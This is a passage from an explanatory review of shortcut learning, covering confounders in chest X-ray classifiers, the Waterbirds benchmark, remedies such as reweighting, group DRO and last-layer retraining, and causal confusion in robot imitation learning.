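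Evidence about chest drains is weaker. Doctors use drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can detect the drain instead of the collapse. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. The AUC for a collapsed lung was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without, compared with 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network they cite. They also found signs of a scanner shortcut, but one of the two scanners had only four test images of a collapsed lung. Of five images they examined by eye, three labelled "no drain" did contain one.

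In the causal graph, a drain is an effect of the disease, like the colour that depended on the digit's label, and not a sign of a common cause. Since doctors in many hospitals use drains for a collapsed lung, comparing hospitals may not expose the shortcut. Zech and colleagues note that a model that relies on drains might work well at new hospitals and still be of little use, because a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department doesn't have a drain yet.

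### Recording the hospital and balancing the rates

The simplest remedy for a common cause is to record it. If each scan comes with the name of its hospital, an analyst can separate the evidence in the lung from the local disease rate. At the new hospital, the odds of disease start at 1/9, and the sign raises them to 5/9, which is the correct probability of 36%.

This calculation assumes that somebody knows the local rate and that the likelihood ratio is 5 everywhere. The ratio could be higher on a ward where the disease is more advanced and the sign therefore more common. A loose labelling rule like Mount Sinai's could lower it, because more of the patients labelled "pneumonia" would lack the sign. Recording the hospital is also not enough if the disease rate and the scanner vary between departments, as at Mount Sinai.

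Another remedy is to reweight the training data so that every hospital has the same disease rate. If V is the hospital, each scan gets the weight

u(y, v) = P(Y = y) P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v)

With 500 scans from each of the first two hospitals, the weights are as follows.

| Patients | Scans | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, pneumonia | 150 | 0.53 | 80 |
| First hospital, no pneumonia | 350 | 1.20 | 420 |
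| Second hospital, pneumonia | 10 | 8.00 | 80 |
| Second hospital, no pneumonia | 490 | 0.86 | 420 |

Both hospitals now have a pneumonia rate of 16%, and a patient with the sign has a 49% chance of pneumonia whatever the markings. But ten patients count as eighty, so anything unusual about those ten has a large influence. An average over the 160 weighted pneumonia patients is only about as precise as an average over 37 equally weighted patients. Reweighting also requires overlap. If the second hospital had no pneumonia patients, there would be none to give more weight to. The 49% is also correct only at a hospital with a 16% rate, so the new hospital would still have to adjust for its own rate.

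Zech and colleagues achieved the same thing by sampling a balanced training set. The network trained on it did almost equally well at the hospitals in that set and at Indiana, but it no longer had the high internal score.

Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, point out that rebalancing data by a confounder requires a record of it. They study an alternative, causal bootstrapping, which resamples the data to imitate an intervention on the disease. It can handle an unrecorded confounder if the data include a mediator, such as a biomarker, that carries the whole effect of the disease on the image, and if the confounder influences the mediator only through the disease. The method therefore requires a recorded mediator and a correct causal graph instead of a recorded confounder.

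### Penalizing dependence on the hospital

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine the weights with a penalty. An auxiliary label is a record of the suspected shortcut, such as the hospital, which the method needs during training but not afterwards. If φ(x) is the network's internal representation of an image and h turns it into a prediction, the method minimizes

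Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²

where ℓ is the prediction error and α sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the weighted distribution of φ differs between images with V = 0 and images with V = 1. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

The penalty can do harm without the weights. In our example, the sign appears in 22% of patients at the first hospital and 11% at the second, only because more patients at the first have pneumonia. An unweighted penalty would count this difference as dependence on the hospital and train the network not to use the lung. With the weights, the sign appears in 16% of patients at both hospitals. In theory, the weights alone are enough with unlimited data, but in a finite sample the penalty makes the result less variable.

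Makar and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They left out most of the healthy women, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men didn't. The table gives the average AUC over five runs.

| Method | Same correlation as in training | No correlation between sex and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
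| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best once the correlation disappeared. Ordinary training scored surprisingly low on familiar data, where the shortcut could have helped it. Its scores varied a lot between runs, so some of the deficit may come from unstable training rather than the shortcut.

The guarantees for this method require that someone knows the shortcut in advance and records it, and that every combination of shortcut and label occurs. The shortcut and the label may be correlated, but neither may cause the other, and everything the label contributes to the image must be recoverable from the image. New environments may change the correlation between shortcut and label, but not the overall disease rate or the way the disease looks. The new hospital violates the condition on the disease rate because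 its rate is 10%.

Hospitals may also differ in ways that matter medically. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that scanner and hospital can correlate with disease severity or lesion visibility. A model that has to ignore the hospital may then lose useful medical information along with the shortcut.

### Testing for a cause nobody recorded

If a common cause is missing from the records, a single dataset can't in general reveal it. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, note that infinitely many models with hidden variables fit any distribution of the recorded variables. Extra assumptions can narrow them down. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, treat the data as a mixture of hidden groups, such as patients with different types of diabetes, who receive different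 insulin doses and respond differently. If the groups have enough structure for an algorithm to separate them, the algorithm can estimate the effect of insulin within each group.

Differences between environments offer another way. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, developed a test for studies of a treatment and its outcome. For example, suppose doctors give a higher dose A of a drug to sicker patients, nobody records how sick the patients are, and the drug does nothing. Hospitals also differ in their usual dose, α. Let U be the severity of the illness and Y the later symptoms:

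A = α + U + N

Y = U

where U and the noise N are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression of symptoms on dose then gives a different line at each hospital.

| Usual dose | Fitted line |
|---|---|
| 2 | Y = A/2 − 1 |
| 4 | Y = A/2 − 2 |
| 6 | Y = A/2 − 3 |

At each hospital, the drug appears to make symptoms worse by half a point per unit. Data from one hospital can't show whether the drug really does harm. But if it did and severity played no part, there would be no reason for the constant in the line to fall as the usual dose rises. The test looks for such links between how hospitals assign a treatment and how outcomes appear to depend on it.

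Karlsson and Krijthe assume that all environments share one causal graph and that treatment policies vary independently of the processes that produce outcomes. The second assumption would be false if hospitals with poor results responded by changing their doses. They also assume that the statistical models have the right form and that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If the test finds a link, the cause could be hidden confounding or a failure of at least one of these assumptions. Finding no link doesn't prove that there is no confounder. And since each hospital supplies only one fitted line, a pattern across three hospitals could easily be a coincidence.

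Reddy and Balasubramanian also try to measure the strength of confounding. One of their measures compares seeing one variable with setting it, does the same for the other variable, and takes the smaller of the two disagreements, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the table of storks and births, this measure is 0 if either variable causes the other, because seeing and setting then agree in one direction. It is about 0.18 if development causes both.

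This comparison requires environments in which an outside change has affected the variables. Reddy and Balasubramanian also assume that such changes affect only a few variables at a time and are independent of one another, and that the causal graph stays the same. Both methods require a record of which environment each observation came from. They could detect an unrecorded difference between patients at several known hospitals, but not a hospital effect in pooled X-rays if nobody recorded which hospital each one came from.

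### Causal diagrams before data collection

Most of these remedies depend on what the records contain, so it is best to think about common causes before collecting the data. Garcea, Morra and Lamberti (2021), in *On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets*, recommend drawing a causal diagram of the whole process, including how people will select and label the examples. They adapt a template for medical images where the image depends on the disease, the patient's anatomy and the acquisition conditions, such as the type of scanner. The designer then looks for common causes, checks how the training data might differ from the data in later use, and decides what to sample evenly.

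The diagram also has to show where the labels come from. If a radiologist labels a scan for prostate cancer by looking at it, altering the scan might change the label, but it would not change a label that came from a biopsy. Biopsies create a selection problem, though, because doctors usually perform them only on patients whose scans look suspicious.

Garcea and colleagues also apply the method to cameras that detect wet roads. The site, the time of day and the season are common causes, because they affect both how often the road is wet and how the picture looks. The annotators see only the picture, so if the water is hidden from view, they will label a wet road as dry. From the diagram, the designers can see that resampling the images might correct for differences in how often each site is wet.

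For the pneumonia X-rays, such a diagram would have arrows from the hospital to the scanner, the choice of patients and the labelling rule. Those arrows would be reasons to record the hospital, department and scanner for every image, to use one labelling rule throughout, and to look for enough sick and healthy patients on each type of scanner. Garcea and colleagues stress that this takes expert knowledge of the field, and a diagram won't help with a cause that its designers have left out. But they wouldn't have to foresee every detail. For example, a record of the scanner's manufacturer would have been enough to separate the images whose colours Mount Sinai's archive inverted, even if nobody had predicted the inversion.

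## Waterbirds: when the data suffice and training still picks the shortcut

In the hospital example, the optimal predictor used the scanner markings because the sign on the lung did not perfectly predict the disease. In the Waterbirds image dataset, the core feature perfectly predicts the label and every combination of core feature and shortcut occurs, yet ordinary training still produces networks that rely partly on the shortcut.

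Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class are on the matching background.

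| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird is C, the background is S and the label is Y. Predicting from the bird gives no errors on these 4,795 images, while predicting from the background gives 240. Sagawa and colleagues chose the background to suit the label, much as Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colours of their digits, but did not flip any labels first. The background therefore adds no information about the label once we know the bird. Since all four combinations occur, the optimal predictor ignores the background.

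*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses a corrected version of the labels, so the originals contain some errors. If a mistake applies to a whole species, the bird still determines the recorded label. Even if 1% of labels were wrong at random, the label would match the bird 84% of the time when bird and background disagree, so the bird would still be the best predictor of the label.

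### A high average and a low minimum

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues measured it on a test set that splits each class of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, starting from weights pretrained on other photographs. It reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst group.

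The two numbers can differ so much because the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers a network's average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A rule that used only the background would average 95% and score zero in the worst group. The network did better on both measures, so it was also using the bird.

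Ordinary training on the same dataset has since produced higher worst-group scores, 74.8% in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) and 81.2% in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026), which gave the two classes equal weight. The images were the same, so the differences come from the training.

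Sagawa and colleagues also tried limiting how closely the network could fit the training images, either by penalizing large weights or by stopping early. They compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize max_g R_g(θ)

where R_g(θ) is the average loss in group g for a network with weights θ.

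| Training | Ordinary: average, test images | Ordinary: worst group, training images | Ordinary: worst group, test images | Group DRO: worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every training image | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Group DRO does best when the network can't fit every training image. A network that fits them all has almost no loss in any group, which leaves no worst group to improve. Group DRO also requires a record of each training image's background.

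### Why networks learn the background first

After early stopping, the ordinary network behaved much like the background-only rule. Fazla and Hashemi directly observed a network learning backgrounds before birds. They separated the birds from their backgrounds and, every few epochs (passes through the training data), showed the network each part alone. Its response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds.

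They explain this with a simplified model in which the background has strength β_s, the bird has strength β_c, and a share α of images have matching backgrounds. The network learns the background first if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training images (α = 0.95), so the model learns the background first unless the bird's signal is at least 90% as strong as the background's. This tendency to learn easy features first is called simplicity bias. Early in training, it lowers the loss on images with matching backgrounds below log 2, the loss from giving both labels a 50% chance, and raises the loss on the exceptions above it. If α were 0.5, the background would have no advantage, however easy it was to detect.

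Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, distinguish a feature's predictability, meaning how well it predicts the label, from its availability, meaning how readily the network learns it. They measure availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Each feature of this kernel has a number λ, its eigenvalue, and in their simplified setting the error along that feature after time t shrinks in proportion to

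e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the background's λ is ten times the bird's. By the time the background's error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the bird's is still at 63%. In real datasets, Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts had lower predictability but higher availability than core features. In Waterbirds, the features with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on the background.

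A model that learns the shortcut first doesn't always keep it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments on coloured digits in which colour dominated early in training and the digit dominated later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, while training on smaller batches, which makes each step more random, weakened it. The paper's theory also predicts that small batches favour the core feature, but it assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features.

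### Why 240 exceptions are not enough

Suppose a network has learned only the background and gives the matching label a 95% chance. Its average loss is about 0.20, which is 71% lower than the 0.69 of a network that gives both labels a 50% chance. The 240 exceptions account for three-quarters of the remaining loss, so they still affect training, but the 56 waterbirds on land contribute only 0.035 of the 0.20.

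If the network can't fit every training image, getting the rare group wrong raises the average loss least. With a strong penalty on large weights, ordinary training got 97.6% of all training images right but only 35.7% of the worst group. Without the penalty, the network got every training image right. However, it can fit the 56 waterbirds on land either by recognizing waterbirds or by memorizing details of individual images, such as an unusual branch. Both methods bring the training loss close to zero, but only recognizing waterbirds works on new images. Longer training overcame the shortcut in the audio-video experiment, but here each pass repeats the same 56 images.

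*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) is an early study of why training fails on tasks like this. Earlier explanations depended on the core feature being only partly predictive of the label, or harder to learn than the shortcut. Nagarajan et al. studied tasks where neither was true. In the simplest task, the core feature and the shortcut each take two values, giving four points on a plane. If all four points occur, however rarely, the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin ignores the shortcut completely.

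Real images in a group aren't identical, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that this changes the result. Fitting many varied examples takes larger weights than fitting a few, so a classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for most images and memorizing the exceptions. They call this geometric skew. If each image has details unrelated to those of any other, the size of the weights needed to memorize n images grows with √n, so 240 images need weights less than a quarter as large as 4,795 do. They also describe a statistical skew, in which gradient descent puts weight on the shortcut early in training and then takes very long to remove it, even in the four-point example.

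Lim and colleagues show that the preference for wide margins isn't the whole explanation, because the shortcut can still dominate after training methods control the margin. In their linear model, the weight on a group's typical pattern is

πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m the strength of its pattern and V the average variance within groups. This formula assumes that the groups' patterns don't overlap. If m and V are both 1, a group with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and a group with 2.5% gets 0.024. If V is only 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. So a rare group counts for little mainly because the images within each group vary. Lim and colleagues found similar behaviour in non-linear networks, including a ResNet-18.

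Larger networks may help when the data are sufficient. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that, on artificial data with a complicated but learnable rule, networks relied less on the shortcut when they had more capacity and more when the task was harder. A larger network did not help in the audio-video experiment, but the data there contained no exceptions to learn from.

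### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies a gull in a forest may still have recognized the gull. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy with the backgrounds and with plain grey in their place.

| Training images | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
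|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Once the background was removed, all four networks recognized the birds about equally well. The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the shortcut, yet it scored only 75.2% on normal images, presumably because it had never seen a bird in front of scenery. A low worst-group score alone therefore does not prove that a network learned the shortcut. The better evidence against the network trained on 95% matches is its comparison with the network trained on balanced data, which also saw scenery and scored 91.9%.

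The last layer of a network adds up the features from earlier layers, each with its own weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, the network's output was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. For example, a gull might add 2 points towards "waterbird" while a forest subtracts 3, so the total is -1 and the network predicts "landbird". Halving the weight on the background would raise the total to +0.5, and the network would correctly predict "waterbird".

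Their method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. With images held out from the original training, it reached 92.1% accuracy in the worst group and 96.7% on average, according to Fazla and Hashemi's comparison. With training images instead, Mulchandani and Kim report 90.2% and 97.0%. Held-out images probably work better because the network may have memorized the exceptions in its training data, which makes its features look more reliable on those images than they are.

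So the network fails on Waterbirds mostly because of how it weights its features, not because it hasn't learned what birds look like. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) explains why this is possible. In its experiments, separate parts of the network learned the core feature and the shortcut, and the shortcut remained even after the network had fully learned the core feature.

The earlier training on other photographs may have supplied some of the bird features, especially in the network that never saw a mismatched background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture (the core feature) in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched, the network's worst-group accuracy was zero. Retraining the last layer still recovered the core feature well if it was a harder digit or an item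 of clothing, but less well if it was a car or truck. In these cases, the balanced images also provided overlap that the original training data lacked.

Training on much larger collections doesn't necessarily remove the background from a model's features either. Fazla and Hashemi found that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with accompanying text, gave very similar representations to some pairs of Waterbirds images with similar backgrounds but quite different birds. These are selected examples, not an accuracy score, and a classifier built on CLIP might still use the bird. The scores in this section come from much smaller networks, so they don't show how well current large pretrained models would do. A high score from those models would be hard to interpret, because the bird photographs come from a 2011 collection and may be in their training data.

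### Removing the examples that teach the shortcut

Mulchandani and Kim asked which training images cause a network to learn a shortcut. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and estimated each image's difficulty from a network's error on it early in training. They then drew a line through the middle of each of 100 images from one class (0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. They tested it on images from another class with the same line drawn on them.

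The line made the network misclassify almost none of the test images when the 100 images were the easiest in their class, and almost all of them when the 100 were the hardest. The object in an easy image is enough to bring the loss down, so the line adds little, but in a hard image the line may be the most useful clue. Unlike Waterbirds, the training data lacked one combination, because no image from the other class had a line. The data were consistent with both rules, and which one the network learned depended on how hard the 100 images were.

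This suggests removing the hardest images before training. If the shortcut is weak, it appears about equally often in easy and hard images, so removing the hardest few in each class also removes the ones from which the model learns the shortcut. In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim says the technique works "even when you have no idea what spurious correlations the AI is relying on".

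On Waterbirds, however, the method needs to know each image's background. The shortcut there is strong, so the hardest images are mainly exceptions to it, and removing them would make the network even less likely to use the bird. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used records of the background to remove hard images only from the two large groups, and made the classes equal in size. The table compares their result with last-layer retraining and with the experiments of Fazla and Hashemi, who trained networks on a tenth of the data.

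| Method | Uses group labels in training | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Mulchandani and Kim | No | 74.8% | 98.1% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced training images | Yes | 90.2% | 97.0% |
| Removing hard images from the large groups | Yes | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary training, Fazla and Hashemi | No | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Random tenth of the data | No | 62.2% | 96.7% |
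| Random tenth, balanced by group | Yes | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Tenth chosen by Fazla and Hashemi's method | No | 91.9% | 92.8% |

Removing hard images raised worst-group accuracy by 16 percentage points but lowered average accuracy by almost 6. Last-layer retraining achieved nearly the same worst-group accuracy with a much smaller drop in average accuracy. Training on a random but balanced tenth of the data did at least as well as removing hard images, which suggests that much of the benefit of pruning on Waterbirds may come from making the groups more equal rather than from removing difficult birds.

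Fazla and Hashemi's method tries to find the exceptions without a record of the background. It trains one network with extra weight on the images it already classifies easily, so it learns mainly the background. It then trains a second network to predict what the background network can't, which makes the second network concentrate on the bird. Images with a high loss in the background network are likely exceptions, so the method selects them first. It fills the remaining places with matching images of varied difficulty, as measured by the bird network.

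The separation is necessary because a single difficulty score reflects both the bird and the background. Fazla and Hashemi show that a bird's score on a standard difficulty measure can change considerably when they remove the background. Training on the hardest tenth of images by that score gave 88% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, where hard images are often exceptions, but only 29% on UrbanCars-B, another image benchmark.

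Deleting images after training is much less effective. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), networks learned a shortcut from a few examples. The researchers then deleted those examples and trained for 70 more epochs, but the networks relied on the shortcut about as much as before. Deletion removes examples that teach the shortcut but adds none where it fails, whereas the balanced images used in last-layer retraining include such examples.

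### Choosing useful counterexamples

Someone building a dataset therefore has to consider the number and variety of counterexamples, as well as whether every combination occurs. Sagawa and colleagues list 17 kinds of waterbird, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land average about three per kind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that worst-group accuracy fell for most methods when the mix of species in the rare group changed. It fell by about 35% for one method that had done very well on the original data.

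An image's difficulty matters whether it follows the correlation or breaks it. A blurred duck on a lake makes a network more likely to rely on the lake, while a blurred duck in a forest may only lead it to memorize the forest. It seems sensible to collect clear images of birds on unusual backgrounds and to include harder birds on both usual and unusual backgrounds. This advice is an inference, because the experiments only selected or removed existing images.

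Designers also need enough counterexamples for testing. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their validation and test sets by pasting more birds onto the rarer backgrounds, but they point out that people usually draw validation data at random from whatever they have collected. A random fifth of the 56 waterbirds on land would be about 11 images, so one mistake would change that group's accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

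## Robot demonstrations: variety within and between datasets

In imitation learning, a model called a policy learns to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction, with what the expert saw as the input and what the expert did as the label. But a robot's mistakes change what its camera records next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't affect the next photograph.

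*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two driving models. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

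For example, suppose a camera records 30 frames a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of the minute's 1,800 frames, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends. It is 99.9% accurate, but a car that follows it never brakes, because the light stays off until somebody presses the pedal. The problem appears only when the policy drives and its own actions control the light, so more recordings of the same driver wouldn't expose it.

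If the view of the road fully explains the braking, the light adds no information, and the two exceptional frames provide overlap, so the optimal predictor ignores the light. Training may not find that predictor, however, as in Waterbirds. If the camera doesn't capture the reason for braking, such as a siren, even the optimal predictor uses the light, as with the scanner markings on the X-rays. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard in this case as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

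De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated control tasks. Policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the policies with this input predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

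### Testing which features matter

If the input has n features, the expert might be using any of 2ⁿ sets of features. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any of these sets by hiding a random selection of features in each example and marking in its input which ones were hidden. They then used interventions to choose between the sets.

One method lets the policies act and records each policy's total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to the reward, so there is no need to try every set of features. If policies that use the brake light keep crashing, the light gets a low weight. The other method finds the situations where the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do, and looks for the features whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

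In two simple control tasks, both methods identified the correct features. Letting the policies act brought performance close to that of policies without the misleading information within tens of episodes. Asking the expert took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that needed hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other. But expert queries didn't help in the Atari games, possibly because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict a high score.

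These methods require either a setting where the model can fail safely or an expert who can answer questions. They also work better when each input represents a separate feature, and de Haan and colleagues tested them only in simplified settings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both expert queries and rewards by changing the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a feature that influences the expert.

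### Two laboratories, two camera angles

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction along with the camera images. Developers often train them on pooled data from many laboratories, such as Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million recorded episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different parts of the collection, and only 165 of its 182,158 distinct tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset.

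Xing and colleagues divide the factors behind an observation into task-relevant ones (u, corresponding to C), such as the instruction and the object's position, and task-irrelevant ones (v, corresponding to S), such as the camera angle and background. They assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset, so any dependence comes from pooling the sub-datasets, as it did with the X-rays from different hospitals.

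They measure the dependence with mutual information, I(u, v), which is how much knowing one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy, H, measures a factor's variety in the same unit, so two equally common values have an entropy of one bit and four have two bits. If two equally large sub-datasets share no values of u or v, either factor reveals which sub-dataset an example came from, and the mutual information is exactly one bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of the two factors:

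2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 4 / (D + 4)

where D is the total entropy of both factors within the two sub-datasets. More variety within the sub-datasets therefore lowers the normalized value. The table applies this measure to some simple cases, where u is the task and v the camera angle.

| Data | Mutual information | Normalized value | Accuracy of guessing the task from the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
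| Two laboratories, each with its own task and its own angle | 1 bit | 1 | 100% |
| The same, but each laboratory has four angles of its own | 1 bit | 0.5 | 100% |
| The same, but both laboratories use the same four angles equally often | 0 bits | 0 | 50% |
| Three laboratories, each with its own task and its own angle | 1.58 bits | 1 | 100% |
| Two laboratories, each with its own angle, its own task and a shared third task | 0.5 bits | 0.4 | 50% |

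Using the same angles in both laboratories removes the dependence, but adding a third isolated laboratory doesn't. In the second row, the normalized value halves even though the task can still be identified exactly from the angle. Variety within each laboratory may make the shortcut harder for a network to learn, but the formula doesn't show that the shortcut has gone.

A second proof covers sub-datasets that share some tasks or angles. It gives an upper limit on the normalized value, which falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and angles. This holds only if the shared tasks and angles are equally common in both. Suppose both laboratories perform two tasks from two angles. The first uses task 1 for 90% of its demonstrations and, independently, the left camera for 90%, while the second uses each for 10%. Then 82% of the demonstrations from the left camera show task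 1, and the mutual information is 0.32 bits rather than zero. Every combination still occurs, so with unlimited data a policy could learn to follow the instruction.

### Experiments with camera angles

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated robot arm that moves a bowl onto a plate. They trained three policies, including π0, a vision-language-action model already trained on large amounts of robot data. The training data had two sub-datasets, each pairing one range of camera angles with one set of starting positions for the bowl. The tests swapped these pairings.

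All three policies relied less on the shortcut when the angles varied more within each sub-dataset or differed less between sub-datasets. In some cases, success on the swapped pairings rose from zero. The researchers widened each range of angles around a fixed centre, which also narrowed the gap between the two ranges, so some of the benefit of wider ranges may have come from the smaller gap.

More variety can also do harm. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of angles from two to ten but gave every task its own angle, one policy's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. They found similar patterns in the real collection. In one sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but not along with the task, so it didn't predict the task. In another, people moving around changed the background when the tasks changed, so the background did predict the task.

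They also fine-tuned π0 for a real robot arm with two cameras. One task was to put a tissue bag on a plate, and the other was to put a snack bag there. Both bags were always on the table. Each task had 20 demonstrations, all from one camera. Human evaluators scored each test from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (a clear shortcut).

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with the cameras swapped |
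|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each from one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| Also a third task, from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Two tasks, with generated images from the other camera's angle | 0.15 | 55% |

With only ten trials per condition, the difference between 75% and 55% could easily be chance, but the rise from 20% to 75% is too large for that. Neither original task appeared from the other camera in training, so the policy applied what it had learned from the third task to the other two. In the audio-video experiment, varying the appearance of some events hadn't helped with the others. π0's earlier training may explain why the two experiments' results differ.

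Xing and colleagues mainly advise varying both kinds of factor within each sub-dataset while keeping them independent, and making sub-datasets overlap on the factors that matter most. Factors that are unimportant or hard to vary should stay the same across all sub-datasets. A constant background can't predict the task, but a policy trained only on that background may fail when it changes.

If complete overlap isn't possible, they recommend that sub-datasets differ less in task-irrelevant factors than in task-relevant ones. In a simple linear model, training initially gives more weight to whichever factor differs more between sub-datasets.

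### Different models trained on the same data

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the simulated experiment with two tasks, each from its own angle, and a wider selection of models. They also tried a training method called task scrubbing. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the result after scrubbing in brackets.

| Model | Follows the camera angle when swapped | Succeeds when swapped | Succeeds on familiar pairings |
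|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% (0%) | 10% (73%) | 62% (74%) |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% (0%) | 4% (64%) | 37% (66%) |
| π0 | 99% (0%) | 0% (48%) | 70% (69%) |
| π0.5, a successor to π0 | 100% (28%) | 0% (28%) | 66% (45%) |

As with the stars and moons, the training data favoured neither the instruction nor the angle. π0 followed the angle. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it still failed 90% of the time when the pairings were swapped. SmolVLA did use shortcuts on a real robot. When both the colour of a cup and the background matched the task in training, it followed those cues in 27.5% of swapped trials.

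The result for π0.5 also weakens one of Xing and colleagues' arguments. They cite the model's success as support for their advice because its developers mostly avoided Open X-Embodiment and used more carefully controlled data. But π0.5 still learned a shortcut when Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on data that contained one.

Task scrubbing adds a classifier trained to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and trains the visual part of the policy to make that classifier fail. This keeps the visual features changing, which makes the instruction a more reliable cue. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the features after training, so scrubbing doesn't remove the information completely. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of the three runs.

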